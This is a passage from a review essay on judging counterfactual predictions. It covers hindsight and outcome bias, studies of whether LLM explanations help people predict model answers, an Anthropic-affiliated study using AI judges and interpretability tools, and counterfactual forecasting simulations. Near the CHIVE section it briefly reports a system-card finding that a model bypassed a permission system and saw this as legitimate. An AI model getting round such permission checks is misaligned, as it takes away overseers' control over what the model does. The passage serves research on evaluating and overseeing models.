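Some of the shift may be reasonable. Fischhoff imagines someone who knows of four wars just like the one in Nepal, two of them won by the Gurkas. If she hears of another Gurka victory, she should raise her estimate of the Gurkas' chances in such wars. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues in which people judged objects and then learned the true values of other objects of the same kind. Their memory of their earlier judgements moved towards the truth, and their estimates for new objects improved. At least part of the bias could therefore be a side effect of learning.

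This matters more for counterfactual predictions than for ordinary forecasts. Suppose half of all patients like ours are so ill that they die on either drug, and the other half survive on either. Before anyone knows the outcome, the patient has a 0.5 chance of surviving on drug B. If she dies on drug A, she must have been in the first half, so her chance of surviving on drug B was 0. A judge who stayed at 0.5 to avoid hindsight bias would be wrong. Hindsight bias in this task means changing the estimate more than the outcome justifies. The size of the justified change depends on how one patient's outcomes on the two drugs are related, which even a perfect trial does not determine.

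Suppose a judge has allowed correctly for the death and believes that drug B had a 0.5 chance of saving the patient. As before, she should give the model's prediction of 0.8 a score of 0.34. Now suppose that hindsight doubles the odds of death in her mind, as it did for Fischhoff's students, and that she comes to think the illness was more likely to kill the patient on any drug. Her estimate of the chance that drug B would have saved the patient falls to 0.33, and the model's score worsens to 0.44. A rival model that predicted 0.2 would get 0.24, although its expected score should also have been 0.34. The judge therefore gives too much credit to predictions that the patient would have died anyway and too little to predictions that drug B would have worked.

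If the judge instead decides that drug A was bound to kill the patient, it will seem obvious that drug B would have saved them, and the judge will give the undeserved credit to the optimistic model. Fischhoff's results don't show which view a judge will prefer, because he asked only about the course of events that people read about, not about how those events would have gone under a different decision.

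### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision or forecast by how it turned out rather than by what was known when it was made. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve it and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when told the operation succeeded and −0.05 when told the man died.

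Participants knew the risk in both versions, so the result of the operation gave them no new information about the quality of the decision. Across all matched pairs, they rated decisions 0.70 points higher after a success. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated decisions higher after successes.

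*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online and found a larger effect. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer from memory.

| Who decided to operate | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
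| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Unlike the 1988 students, most of these participants thought the outcome should count. Only 44 people said it should not, and they too rated the decision higher after a success than after a failure (d = 0.64). Nobody rated the decision without being told an outcome, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from praise after success and how much from blame after failure.

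Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgments. Caplan, Posner and Cheney reported in 1991 that anaesthetists judged identical care differently depending on how badly the patient had been harmed. Of these experiments, theirs is the closest to hospital case review, where doctors judge whether better care would have prevented a death.

In the drug case, the patient's death makes the choice of drug A look worse to the judge than it was, and makes a model that favoured drug B look wise. If the patient had survived on drug A, the same prediction of 0.8 might have seemed pointless. In both cases, no one has seen what drug B would have done. Outcome bias leads judges to give too much credit to predictions that favour the alternative after bad outcomes, and too little after good ones. After the patient's death, it therefore counteracts the effect of hindsight if the judge blames the illness,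 and adds to it if the judge blames the drug.

Baron and Hershey suggested that hindsight bias might cause part of outcome bias, because a failure that looks predictable makes the decision look foolish. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch tested this on people looking back at the 2012 London Olympics, and found that the success of the Games and how foreseeable that success seemed affected evaluations independently. Correcting one bias in a judge might therefore leave the other.

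It can also be fair to consider outcomes, because, as Baron and Hershey point out, an outcome can reveal something about what the decision-maker knew. If a model has read scans that the judge never saw, its success with other patients is some evidence of how good its information is. The judge therefore has a reason to look at the model's record, though a record on observed outcomes may be weak evidence of how good its counterfactual predictions are.

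Another of their experiments also told participants the counterfactual outcome. In one case, a man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300, and he will learn the result of the gamble either way. He takes the $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 15.1 on average when told the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when told it would have won. Across all such cases, the outcome of the option not chosen moved ratings by 5.0 points, about half the effect of the outcome the person actually got (9.9 points).

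Baron and Hershey remark that they couldn't have done this with medical cases, where the outcome of the option not chosen is usually unknown. A person judging medical predictions fills in that outcome from her own beliefs. If she is convinced that drug B would have worked, she may rate the doctor who passed over it, and any model that agreed with him, more harshly than the odds at the time justified.

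### Imagining other histories

People's beliefs about alternative histories also depend on their other beliefs. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalls asking experts in the early 1990s whether the Soviet Union would still have existed if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives tended to say yes and liberals no. The answers followed political views so closely that the question could have been an item on a scale of ideology. Both sides could agree that history might easily have gone differently, since Reagan nearly died when a gunman shot him in 1981, but they disagreed about what would have followed.

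Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 that the Soviet Union would have survived without Reagan. A conservative who puts the probability at 0.9 would give the prediction a score of 0.10, while a liberal who puts it at 0.1 would give it 0.58. Tetlock compares this kind of argument to running experiments in which "you always get to invent the data in the control group".

He also describes experiments on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which he studied with the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow. Some participants say when a peaceful end became inevitable, and others say when every violent end became impossible. The two sets of answers should mirror each other, and they roughly do. But when the researchers first ask people to imagine specific ways the crisis could have turned violent, such as a collision between a Soviet submarine and an American destroyer, people assign too much probability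 to too many scenarios, and their probabilities add up to far more than 1.

The same thing could happen to the judge in the drug case. At first she thinks that the patient would have had a 0.5 chance of dying on drug B. The model then explains three ways in which she might have lived, and the judge considers each in turn:

| What would have happened on drug B | Judge's probability |
|---|---|
| She dies | 0.50 |
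| The drug stops the infection before it spreads | 0.30 |
| The infection spreads, but her kidneys hold out and she recovers | 0.25 |
| Her kidneys fail, but dialysis keeps her alive until she recovers | 0.25 |
| Total | 1.30 |

No two of these can happen together, so the total should not exceed 1. Each estimate may seem sensible alone, because a concrete story is easy to picture. If the judge adds the probabilities of the three ways to survive, she gets 0.8 and gives the model's prediction a score of 0.16. If she subtracts the probability of death from 1, she gets 0.5 and a score of 0.34. Dividing all four estimates by 1.30 makes the total 1 and gives a score of 0.27, but this assumes that she inflated them all by the same proportion. She probably inflated the three survival stories more, because the model described those.

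People can therefore give more credit to a prediction with a detailed explanation than to the same number without one. A pessimistic model could gain credit in the same way by listing several possible causes of death.

### "It almost happened"

Forecasters can also use imagined alternatives to excuse their mistakes. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how forecasters commonly defend a failed forecast by saying that the predicted event almost happened or that it will still happen later. Tetlock had earlier collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, and reported that they reasoned about counterfactuals in self-serving ways. The experts with the greatest need for firm answers were especially reluctant to admit mistakes.

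A judge who trusts a model might make the same excuse for it. Suppose the model gives an event a probability of 0.9 in a computer simulation, and the event doesn't occur when researchers run the simulation. The prediction should get a score of 0.81. But the judge thinks the event nearly happened, so she treats it as 60% true and gives the prediction 0.33.

A judge who excuses a wrong prediction because it was almost right may be reasonable, since a near miss can be real evidence that the predicted event was likely. But some correct predictions were almost wrong. If she reconsiders only the failures, she will make a confident model look better than it is. A cautious model gains less from her leniency because its failures are penalized less to begin with. She could check for this bias by counting how often she has said that a correct prediction almost went wrong.

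### Whether averaging judges helps

Averaging judges has the same limit as reciprocal scoring, because it removes errors that differ from judge to judge but not an error they all share. Suppose each judge's belief about drug B is off by a random amount, typically 0.20, and hindsight also shifts every judge's belief in the same direction by 0.108, the average shift in Fischhoff's experiment. The typical error of the averaged belief (root mean square) then depends on the number of judges as follows.

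| Number of judges | Typical error of the average belief |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.227 |
| 5 | 0.140 |
| 25 | 0.115 |
| Unlimited | 0.108 |

Fischhoff's figures show the same thing without any assumptions about random error, since they are already averages over groups of mostly 13 to 20 students and still show the bias. About 30% of the students who saw an ending did not rate it as more likely than the uninformed group did on average, but this variation did not cancel the shift. Outcome bias should survive averaging for the same reason, as long as every judge knows that the patient died.

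Ideological errors can cancel because they point in opposite directions. One conservative and one liberal with the beliefs above would give the Soviet prediction an average score of 0.34, while three conservatives and one liberal would give it 0.22. Nobody can say which average is closer to the score the prediction deserves, and a balanced panel only ensures that neither side dominates the result.

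Averaging the judges' scores also won't correct the inflated stories if every judge reads the same explanation. It would work better to have some judges score the prediction without its explanation, and others score it without knowing what happened on drug A.

### Remedies

Hiding the outcome is the surest way to prevent hindsight bias, since judges can't be influenced by an outcome they don't know. Fischhoff's uninformed students didn't know the outcome, and the 10.8-point difference between the groups measures the bias that hiding it would prevent. For a counterfactual prediction, though, hiding the outcome also removes evidence. If the model was asked whether a patient would have survived on drug B given that she died on drug A, a judge who doesn't know about the death is answering a different question.

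Asking people to disregard the outcome helps much less. In Fischhoff's experiments it reduced the shift from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference that could have been due to chance. *I knew it all along* describes a later experiment by Fischhoff in which the bias persisted even after he warned people about it and told them to avoid it.

*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a newer, more encouraging result. People first judged an outcome with hindsight and gave it an average probability of 58.85%. When the researchers then asked the same people to judge it from foresight, the average fell to 49.22%, almost exactly the overall foresight average of 49.54%. Unlike Fischhoff's students, these people gave both judgements, which may have made the difference between the two questions clearer to them.

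A judge could do something similar on paper by reading the chart up to the moment when the doctor chose drug A, writing down her belief about drug B and her score, and then reading the rest. If she later changed the score, she would have to explain what the death revealed about the patient's illness. The written score would also protect against false memories like those in the Nixon study. None of these experiments measured how much this procedure would improve scores of counterfactual predictions, and it can't help a judge whose first belief was wrong.

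Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and others, who reduced outcome bias by drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before people gave their ratings. For a model, the equivalent would be to judge its data and reasoning before learning the patient's outcome.

Another remedy is to imagine how things could have turned out differently. In a 2005 study, Tetlock asked some forecasters to recall their old predictions, and asked others to imagine alternative outcomes before recalling theirs. The second group remembered their predictions more accurately. But imagining alternatives also made people's probabilities add up to more than 1 in the missile crisis experiments. A judge who uses this method against hindsight bias may give too much credit to any model that predicts a different outcome.

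The judge can limit this by considering both outcomes equally thoroughly. *Reasons for Confidence* describes a procedure in which people write down all the reasons for and against each of two answers before choosing one and stating their confidence. The judge would likewise list the ways the patient could have died on drug B as fully as the ways she could have lived, give each a probability, and adjust the probabilities until they add up to 1 before scoring the model.

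## People predicting how an AI model answers altered questions

Researchers can put an altered question to a fresh copy of an AI model and record the answer, so they know the counterfactual outcome and can mark people's predictions right or wrong. They can't do this for predictions about a patient, even when the judge takes every precaution against hindsight. In the studies described here, people predict a model's answers, check its explanations or use its advice. Nobody in these studies scores a counterfactual prediction made by a model, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

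### The test step by step

Counterfactual simulatability is how well someone who has seen a model's answer and explanation can predict its answers to altered inputs. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, give an example that runs as follows:

1. A user asks a model whether dolphins swim.
2. The model answers yes.
3. It explains that all aquatic animals swim.
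4. Researchers alter the question to ask whether starfish swim.
5. A person who has read the explanation predicts that the model will answer yes.
6. The researchers put the altered question to the model, and it answers no.

The explanation misled the person, although the model's first answer was correct. The person's task is to predict the model's answer, whether or not that answer is true. If the model had said that starfish swim, the prediction would have been correct even though starfish don't swim. Someone who knows a lot about starfish could therefore do worse on this test than someone who just applies the explanation.

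In 2020, Hase and Bansal studied which kinds of explanation help people predict a model's behaviour. Later researchers adopted a two-phase design, in which people make predictions first without an explanation and then with one. Yanda Chen and others, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), used only the phase with explanations, and measured precision and generality. Precision is the share of altered questions on which people's guesses match the model's answers, counting only questions where the explanation allows a guess. Generality is how varied those questions are. "All aquatic animals swim" has high generality because it applies to sharks, seals and starfish, whereas an explanation about dolphins' tails would apply to few other animals.

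"Do Models Explain Themselves?" found that leading models gave explanations that led people to expect the wrong answers. It also found no correlation between how plausible an explanation seemed and how well it helped people predict the model. This is a problem for a judge who sees only the model's explanation, because plausibility is most of what she can assess.

### Longer answers

A model could word a summary of a news article in many ways, so people can't predict the exact text. Limpijankit and colleagues therefore split each explanation into small units, such as "the summary should include the key event", and checked whether the model's next summary contained them. They did the same for medical advice, using questions that people had sent to a Taiwanese health website. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers, the explanations and three altered inputs for each explanation, and split the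 explanations into units. Human annotators then checked whether each unit applied to the altered input and, if so, whether the new answer contained what the explanation had led them to expect.

| Task | When the model explained itself | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before answering | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | After answering | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | Before answering | 0.20 | 0.51 |
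| Medical advice | After answering | 0.26 | 0.59 |

In the medical task, the new answers lacked nearly half of what annotators expected from the explanations. Some steps of the method also worked less well there. GPT-4 Turbo correctly split 96% of the news explanations but only 57% of the medical ones, and just 52 of the 90 altered medical questions fitted the explanations they were meant to test. To check the method, Limpijankit and colleagues gave the model its old explanation and had it write new answers. Precision rose to 1.00, so they attribute the low medical figures to the model's failure to follow its own explanations.

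The news figures are hard to interpret because there was no comparison without explanations. Almost any summary of a news article includes the key event, so annotators might have found the same units in summaries by a model that gave no explanations.

Annotators agreed more closely about the medical answers (kappa between 0.73 and 0.76) than about the news summaries (0.35 to 0.71), even though the explanations were much less precise in the medical task. Kappa's correction for chance may explain part of the difference if nearly every news unit got the same verdict.

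The annotators also saw the model's new answer, as the AI judge did in the study of 5G networks, and never had to predict it. Someone who reads a summary that mentions the opening ceremony of the Olympics may easily feel that the explanation had led her to expect it. To find out whether she would have expected it, researchers have to ask for her prediction before she sees the summary.

### Twenty-eight people and seven kinds of alteration

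Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth did ask people first, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026). Their 28 volunteers were university students with good English, most of whom used chatbots often. The questions came from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that require some background knowledge.

In one example, the model had answered no when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. In the altered question, the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of standard pins. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5, predicted whether the model would answer yes or no, and wrote a short justification. They had to choose even if they had no idea. In the second phase, they also saw an explanation by GPT-4, the OpenAI model whose answers they were predicting. Its explanation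 for the Oscars was that pins and awards have different purposes and that using the Oscars as pins would probably damage them.

The researchers selected 50 original questions and altered each in seven ways. Language models wrote three of the versions freely, and the other four followed set rules.

| Alteration | Example | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
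| Free rewriting by GPT-3.5 | – | 0.56 | 0.54 | −0.02 |
| Free rewriting by GPT-4 | – | 0.46 | 0.47 | +0.01 |
| Free rewriting by Llama 3.3 | – | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Flipped presupposition | The Oscars now match bowling pins | 0.36 | 0.40 | +0.04 |
| Added context | The possible pet is a large wild tiger | 0.76 | 0.82 | +0.06 |
| Changed word | "Car" becomes "sports car" | 0.76 | 0.80 | +0.04 |
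| Changed quantity | "All birds" becomes "some birds" | 0.82 | 0.84 | +0.02 |
| Overall | | 0.614 | 0.634 | +0.020 |

The kind of alteration affected accuracy far more than the explanation did. People did well when the new question was close to the old one, and the justifications show that many of them assumed the model would answer the same way. When the alteration reversed a condition that the original answer depended on, they did worse than chance, and it's not obvious why. In the full set of questions from which the 50 came, models changed their answer after about 53% of these reversals, so always predicting a change would have been right slightly more than half the time.

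The drug question resembles a flipped presupposition because it replaces drug A, the condition under which the patient died, with drug B. A model's explanation of why she died on drug A might not mention anything that matters on drug B. One participant had this difficulty with a question about whether a dealer could buy a Boeing 737. The explanation covered the case where "all conditions align", but the altered question changed the conditions, so the participant couldn't tell whether the model would give the same answer.

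Explanations helped participants predict the model's answer when they contained a rule that also covered the new question. One participant read that a national programme provides free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to predict the model's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Persuasive details that were irrelevant to the new answer made predictions worse. Hong and Roth describe participants who changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of such details.

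### Whether two points is more than noise

The overall gain of 0.020 is too small to distinguish from chance. Hong and Roth give a figure of 100 questions for each kind of alteration, which could mean 100 in each phase or 50 in each. The total is then either 700 or 350 answers per phase, and the gain is either 14 extra correct answers or seven. If every answer is independent, the standard error of the gain is

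standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n is the number of answers in each phase. This gives 0.026 for 700 answers and 0.037 for 350, so the gain is less than one standard error either way. The 95% range runs from −0.03 to 0.07 with the larger number and from −0.05 to 0.09 with the smaller. Explanations may have helped people a good deal more than two points, or made them slightly worse.

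The calculation is rough because the answers weren't independent. A paired comparison could be more precise if participants saw the same questions in both phases, but with 350 pairs, a net gain of seven would be significant only if no more than 11 answers switched between right and wrong. Only 28 people supplied all the answers, and the seven alterations shared the same 50 original questions, which makes the true uncertainty larger. Everyone also did the phase without explanations first, so practice alone could have produced a gain of this size. A study would need about 9,200 answers in each phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of two points.

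In Hong and Roth's study, when people were given explanations, their accuracy rose on five kinds of question, stayed level on one and fell on one, and no change was larger than six points. In the body of the paper, Hong and Roth call the human gains "modest and uneven", which fits these results better than their claim in the abstract that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for both people and AI judges. They also acknowledge that the sample was too small to detect small effects reliably.

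The AI judges gained much more from the explanations than people did. On average, accuracy rose by about 0.31 for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by about 0.15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. But the AI judges, unlike the people, could decline to predict, and the researchers counted a refusal as a wrong answer. Much of the gain came from fewer refusals. On one set of questions, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy rose from 0.660 without explanations to 0.809 with them. It made a prediction 77% of the time without explanations and 92% of the time with them, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose only from 0.860 to 0.881. If it had tossed a coin instead of declining, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 0.776 to about 0.850, which is half the gain.

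The AI judges were also poor substitutes for the participants. Their predictions matched the participants' only 60% of the time in the first phase and 59% in the second, which would be a kappa of about 0.2 if both groups said yes half the time.

### Confidence without accuracy

The explanations had a much clearer effect on people's confidence than on their accuracy. Mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, which on the labels shown to participants is a move from just above "moderately confident" to well above "confident". Only two more predictions in every hundred were correct.

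Calibration compares accuracy with a stated probability, and nobody knows what probability a rating of 4 stands for, so these results don't establish how overconfident participants were. The table assumes that a rating of 1 means a pure guess, or 0.5, and that the other ratings are evenly spaced up to a top value, for which it gives two possibilities. For simplicity, the calculation uses the average confidence for every prediction.

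| Probability meant by a rating of 5 | Phase | Average confidence as a probability | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Without explanation | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| 1.00 | With explanation | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 0.65 | Without explanation | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 0.65 | With explanation | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.23 |

On the first reading, participants began overconfident and became much more so, and the explanations made their Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. On the second, they began slightly underconfident and the explanations improved their calibration. The second reading is somewhat implausible, since few people would call themselves very confident at 65%, but the ratings can't rule it out. An average also can't show whether people were right more often when they felt surer. Asking participants for a probability between 50% and 100% with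 each prediction would have answered both questions.

Limpijankit and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Steyvers and others, argue that users need to judge a model's knowledge and reliability accurately. A larger experiment, reported in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023), tested how well people judge both a model and themselves. Online, 559 participants each estimated how likely 30 defendants, drawn from real records, were to commit another crime before trial. Some participants saw only the defendant's profile, others also saw an algorithm's risk score, and others saw the score with one of four kinds of explanation. Two of the four were counterfactual, describing changes to the defendant's record that would have reversed the algorithm's rating.

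The explanations didn't improve accuracy over the risk score alone. The average Brier score was 0.24 with the risk score alone and between 0.24 and 0.26 with the explanations, while the algorithm by itself scored 0.20. Participants in every group were on average between "moderately" and "very" confident in their performance, but confidence wasn't significantly associated with performance in any group. People who found the explanations more useful didn't perform better either.

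One group, which saw counterfactual explanations that could vary any part of the defendant's record, had some better results. It was the only group whose opinion of the algorithm's accuracy tracked the accuracy they had experienced, and the only one that did better than the group shown only the algorithm's score on cases the algorithm got wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues made many such comparisons, so one or two could have come out positive by chance. The study also used actual outcomes rather than counterfactual ones. Its evidence on confidence is relevant to people judging counterfactual predictions, who get even less feedback, but it doesn't measure how well they judge them.

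### Court judges and hypothetical defendants

Some people given correct counterfactual information about a model don't use it. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, interviewed eight sitting judges from two American states, all in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that recommends whether to release a defendant before trial. It calculates risk scores from nine facts about the defendant, such as age, earlier convictions and failures to appear in court.

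The court judges first made a decision about an invented defendant while thinking aloud, with the tool's recommendation in view. They then saw which single changes to the defendant's record would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient. The tool is a fixed formula, so the researchers could calculate these counterfactual outcomes exactly. They hoped a court judge might trust the tool less after learning, for example, that its recommendation depended on one missed hearing.

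The court judges mistook the hypothetical changes for facts. One thought the defendant now had one failure to appear instead of two. Others couldn't see how the same man's record had changed in both directions at once. When the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the court judges went back to their original decisions and ignored the new information. After four interviews, the researchers added a live presentation on what the explanations meant and how to use them. Nearly all of the next four court judges could explain the idea correctly, but they still didn't use it.

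One of the eight said it might matter if a single change to the record moved the recommendation several steps, such as from a monthly phone call to home detention. That person would then start to wonder about "the underlying math", which is close to what the researchers had hoped for. The online participants in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues were sometimes more willing to use such information. One usually lowered the risk estimate when a defendant was close to the age at which the algorithm would have lowered it.

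Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training explains the result. Lawyers often ask whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently, but they don't ask what would follow if the defendant had a different past. If so, court judges might have less trouble with the drug question, which is about a doctor acting differently. The study can't settle this because it had eight participants, who completed an average of 4.4 cases each in interviews of about an hour, and none of them predicted or scored anything. It does show that a judge can mistake the condition in a counterfactual prediction for part of the record, so it would be worth asking her to restate the condition before she scores the prediction.

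### Measured edits and AI judges

The largest of these studies had no human participants. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme, used AI judges to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Their method, called CHIVE, works as follows:

1. A model answers a prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots.
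2. Another AI system reads the answers and looks for something unexpected.
3. That system edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the unexpected behaviour still occurs. It does this for 10 to 15 different edits.
4. The researchers turn some of these edits into claims that the edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points.

A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The researchers leave out claims that fall in between. The 50-point threshold makes the "true" labels very reliable, because two batches of 30 answers to the same prompt would rarely differ by even 30 points by chance.

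In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 had to explain a short program containing a function with parameters named max and min. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, it made the mistake in one of 30. As in a trial, the two batches give only rates, but if those rates are accurate, the new names would have prevented at least 25 of every 26 mistakes.

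The AI judges read the original conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. An activation oracle answers questions about these numbers, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labelled features. The table gives results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

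| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools changed predictions for the worse about as often as for the better. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude more often predicted that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. The tool's descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only three of 479 true claims.

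These figures measure only how well the AI judges ranked the claims, so a judge that halved all its probabilities would get the same result, although its calibration would be quite different. The claims were also a favourable selection, because the researchers removed those with vague causes, several changes at once or results that didn't reproduce. They report that the tools gave no benefit on the unfiltered claims either. The results may not carry over to human readers, since Hong and Roth's AI judges often disagreed with people on a similar task.

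Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether models can predict themselves. They asked two of Alibaba's Qwen models whether removing a hint from a question would change their answer. Before training, the smaller model answered yes almost every time and the larger one almost never, whether or not the hint had mattered. Training on thousands of measured edits improved both models' predictions considerably. But when other models were trained on the same data, they predicted the original model as well as it predicted itself. This suggests that the self-predicting models had learned general patterns of behaviour and had no special access to their own workings. Earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions about whether models have such access. When the researchers trained models to explain their behaviour freely, the explanations helped weak AI judges but misled strong ones, because the explanations'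 confident, specific counterfactual claims were often wrong.

Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, usually on questions where nobody knows the truth. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a finding that a model saw its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. This finding is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the system had it thought doing so was illegitimate, which is a counterfactual prediction. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive evidence unless an experiment supports them, but note that the behaviour in system cards is often more complex than the behaviour they tested.

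The CHIVE data already contain almost everything needed for a direct test of human judges: counterfactual predictions made by AI systems, the reasons behind them and the measured outcomes. People would only have to score the predictions before learning the outcomes. One of the researchers' examples shows how such judgments could go wrong. A user asked Gemma what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called xqc. It had copied the name from an unrelated setting, and when the researchers changed that setting, the behaviour disappeared. An AI judge using only the conversation gave a probability of 0.56 that this edit would change the behaviour. With the natural-language autoencoder, which described the model as listing famous streamers, the judge gave 0.32. Since the edit did change the behaviour, the Brier scores for the two predictions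 are 0.19 and 0.46.

Suppose a person is convinced by the story about famous streamers in the tool's output and puts the probability that the edit matters at 0.2. She will score the first prediction at 0.29 and the second at 0.17, and so prefer the worse one.

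## Simulated worlds and randomised trials

Researchers can save a simulated world, change one decision and run both versions to the end. A randomised trial also tests both conditions, though on different people. Either design can supply something like the missing outcome for the patient who died on drug A. But in the studies described here, people and AI models make forecasts, and nobody scores a model's counterfactual prediction, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

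### The FOCUS programme

Intelligence analysts make counterfactual predictions whenever they review a failure. If a review concludes that they would have avoided a mistake by checking their assumptions, their agency may turn that conclusion into standard practice without testing it. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran a research programme called FOCUS to improve such predictions. The programme's archived page, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, says that hardly anyone had measured how accurate these predictions were, and that there was little evidence that agencies usually drew the right lessons.

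Since nobody can rerun history, IARPA's FOCUS program had hundreds of people forecast outcomes in complex simulations. IARPA's summary says the program helped analysts correctly work out how history would have gone if someone had acted differently, but it gives no accuracy figures, so the forecasters could have improved from poor to mediocre or from good to excellent. *The “What If” Continuum*, an announcement by one of the contractors, Charles River Analytics, describes a $4.5 million project to stop analysts from considering only one chain of events, but it doesn't give results either.

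*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021), a conference poster, reports on a counterfactual forecasting competition funded by IARPA, but gives only relative figures. The poster doesn't name FOCUS, but its contract number is two higher than the one on Charles River's FOCUS project, so it very probably belongs to the same programme. Participants trained for an hour on one of five simulations, among them the board game Stratego and the card game Hanabi, and for three hours on a method of analysis. Teams of three then spent 12 hours over six days answering 18 questions about three counterfactual scenarios, or about 40 minutes per question.

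Participants first studied what had actually happened in the game. They then drew up a causal model with at least five factors and assigned probabilities to a set of possible answers. Finally, they discussed their disagreements as a team and revised their forecasts.

The researchers compared methods of combining the three members' forecasts. The table shows how much each method changed the team's error compared with a simple average, so negative numbers are improvements.

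| How the forecasts were combined | Change in error |
|---|---|
| Including each member's earlier forecast as well as the final one | −0.0066 |
| More weight for members who followed the method closely | −0.0052 |
| More weight for members who talked more | −0.0047 |
| More weight for members with better scores on numeracy and reasoning tests | −0.0023 |
| More weight for members who were more confident | −0.0009 |
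| More weight for members who were more accurate about factual outcomes | +0.0019 |
| More weight for members whose teammates had more confidence in them | +0.0034 |

The poster doesn't give the scale of the error, the number of teams or any margins of error, so some of these differences may be chance. Still, giving more weight to people who were accurate about what did happen made forecasts of what would have happened slightly worse. This result doesn't support treating a model's accuracy on observed outcomes as a reason to trust its counterfactual predictions. Giving more weight to members who were confident in themselves helped only slightly, and giving more weight to those whose teammates had confidence in them made the forecasts worse.

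The best method used forecasts that people had made before talking to their teammates. Widmer and colleagues found this surprising, since discussion should improve a forecast, but pointed out that participants had done most of their analysis before the discussion. A panel of judges could easily copy this by having each member write down a score before discussing and averaging those scores with the final ones.

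### A saved game with one thing changed

A more recent project has published much fuller results, mostly for AI models. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, use Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight each other. Their test of counterfactual forecasts works as follows:

1. Computer-controlled players play the game to turn 60, and the researchers save it.
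2. The forecaster reads a report on the game so far, with about 300 lines of tables and events and six maps.
3. The researchers copy the saved game and change one thing in the copy, such as a civilisation's form of government.
4. The forecaster, told of the change, gives a probability for some later event, such as a civilisation's treasury passing a certain level.
5. The computer plays the copy to a later turn.
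6. The researchers score the forecast against what happened in the copy.

The researchers make the change themselves, so forecasters have no reason to wonder what led to it. They would need to consider this with a mask mandate that a government imposes when a pandemic is severe.

Most of the questions don't involve a change to the game world. The main set has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 questions about quantities, drawn from 11 game worlds and covering outcomes 30 to 210 turns ahead. In one world, the Komi civilisation has 19 cities at turn 60, and forecasters estimate how likely it is to have more than 25 at turn 240.

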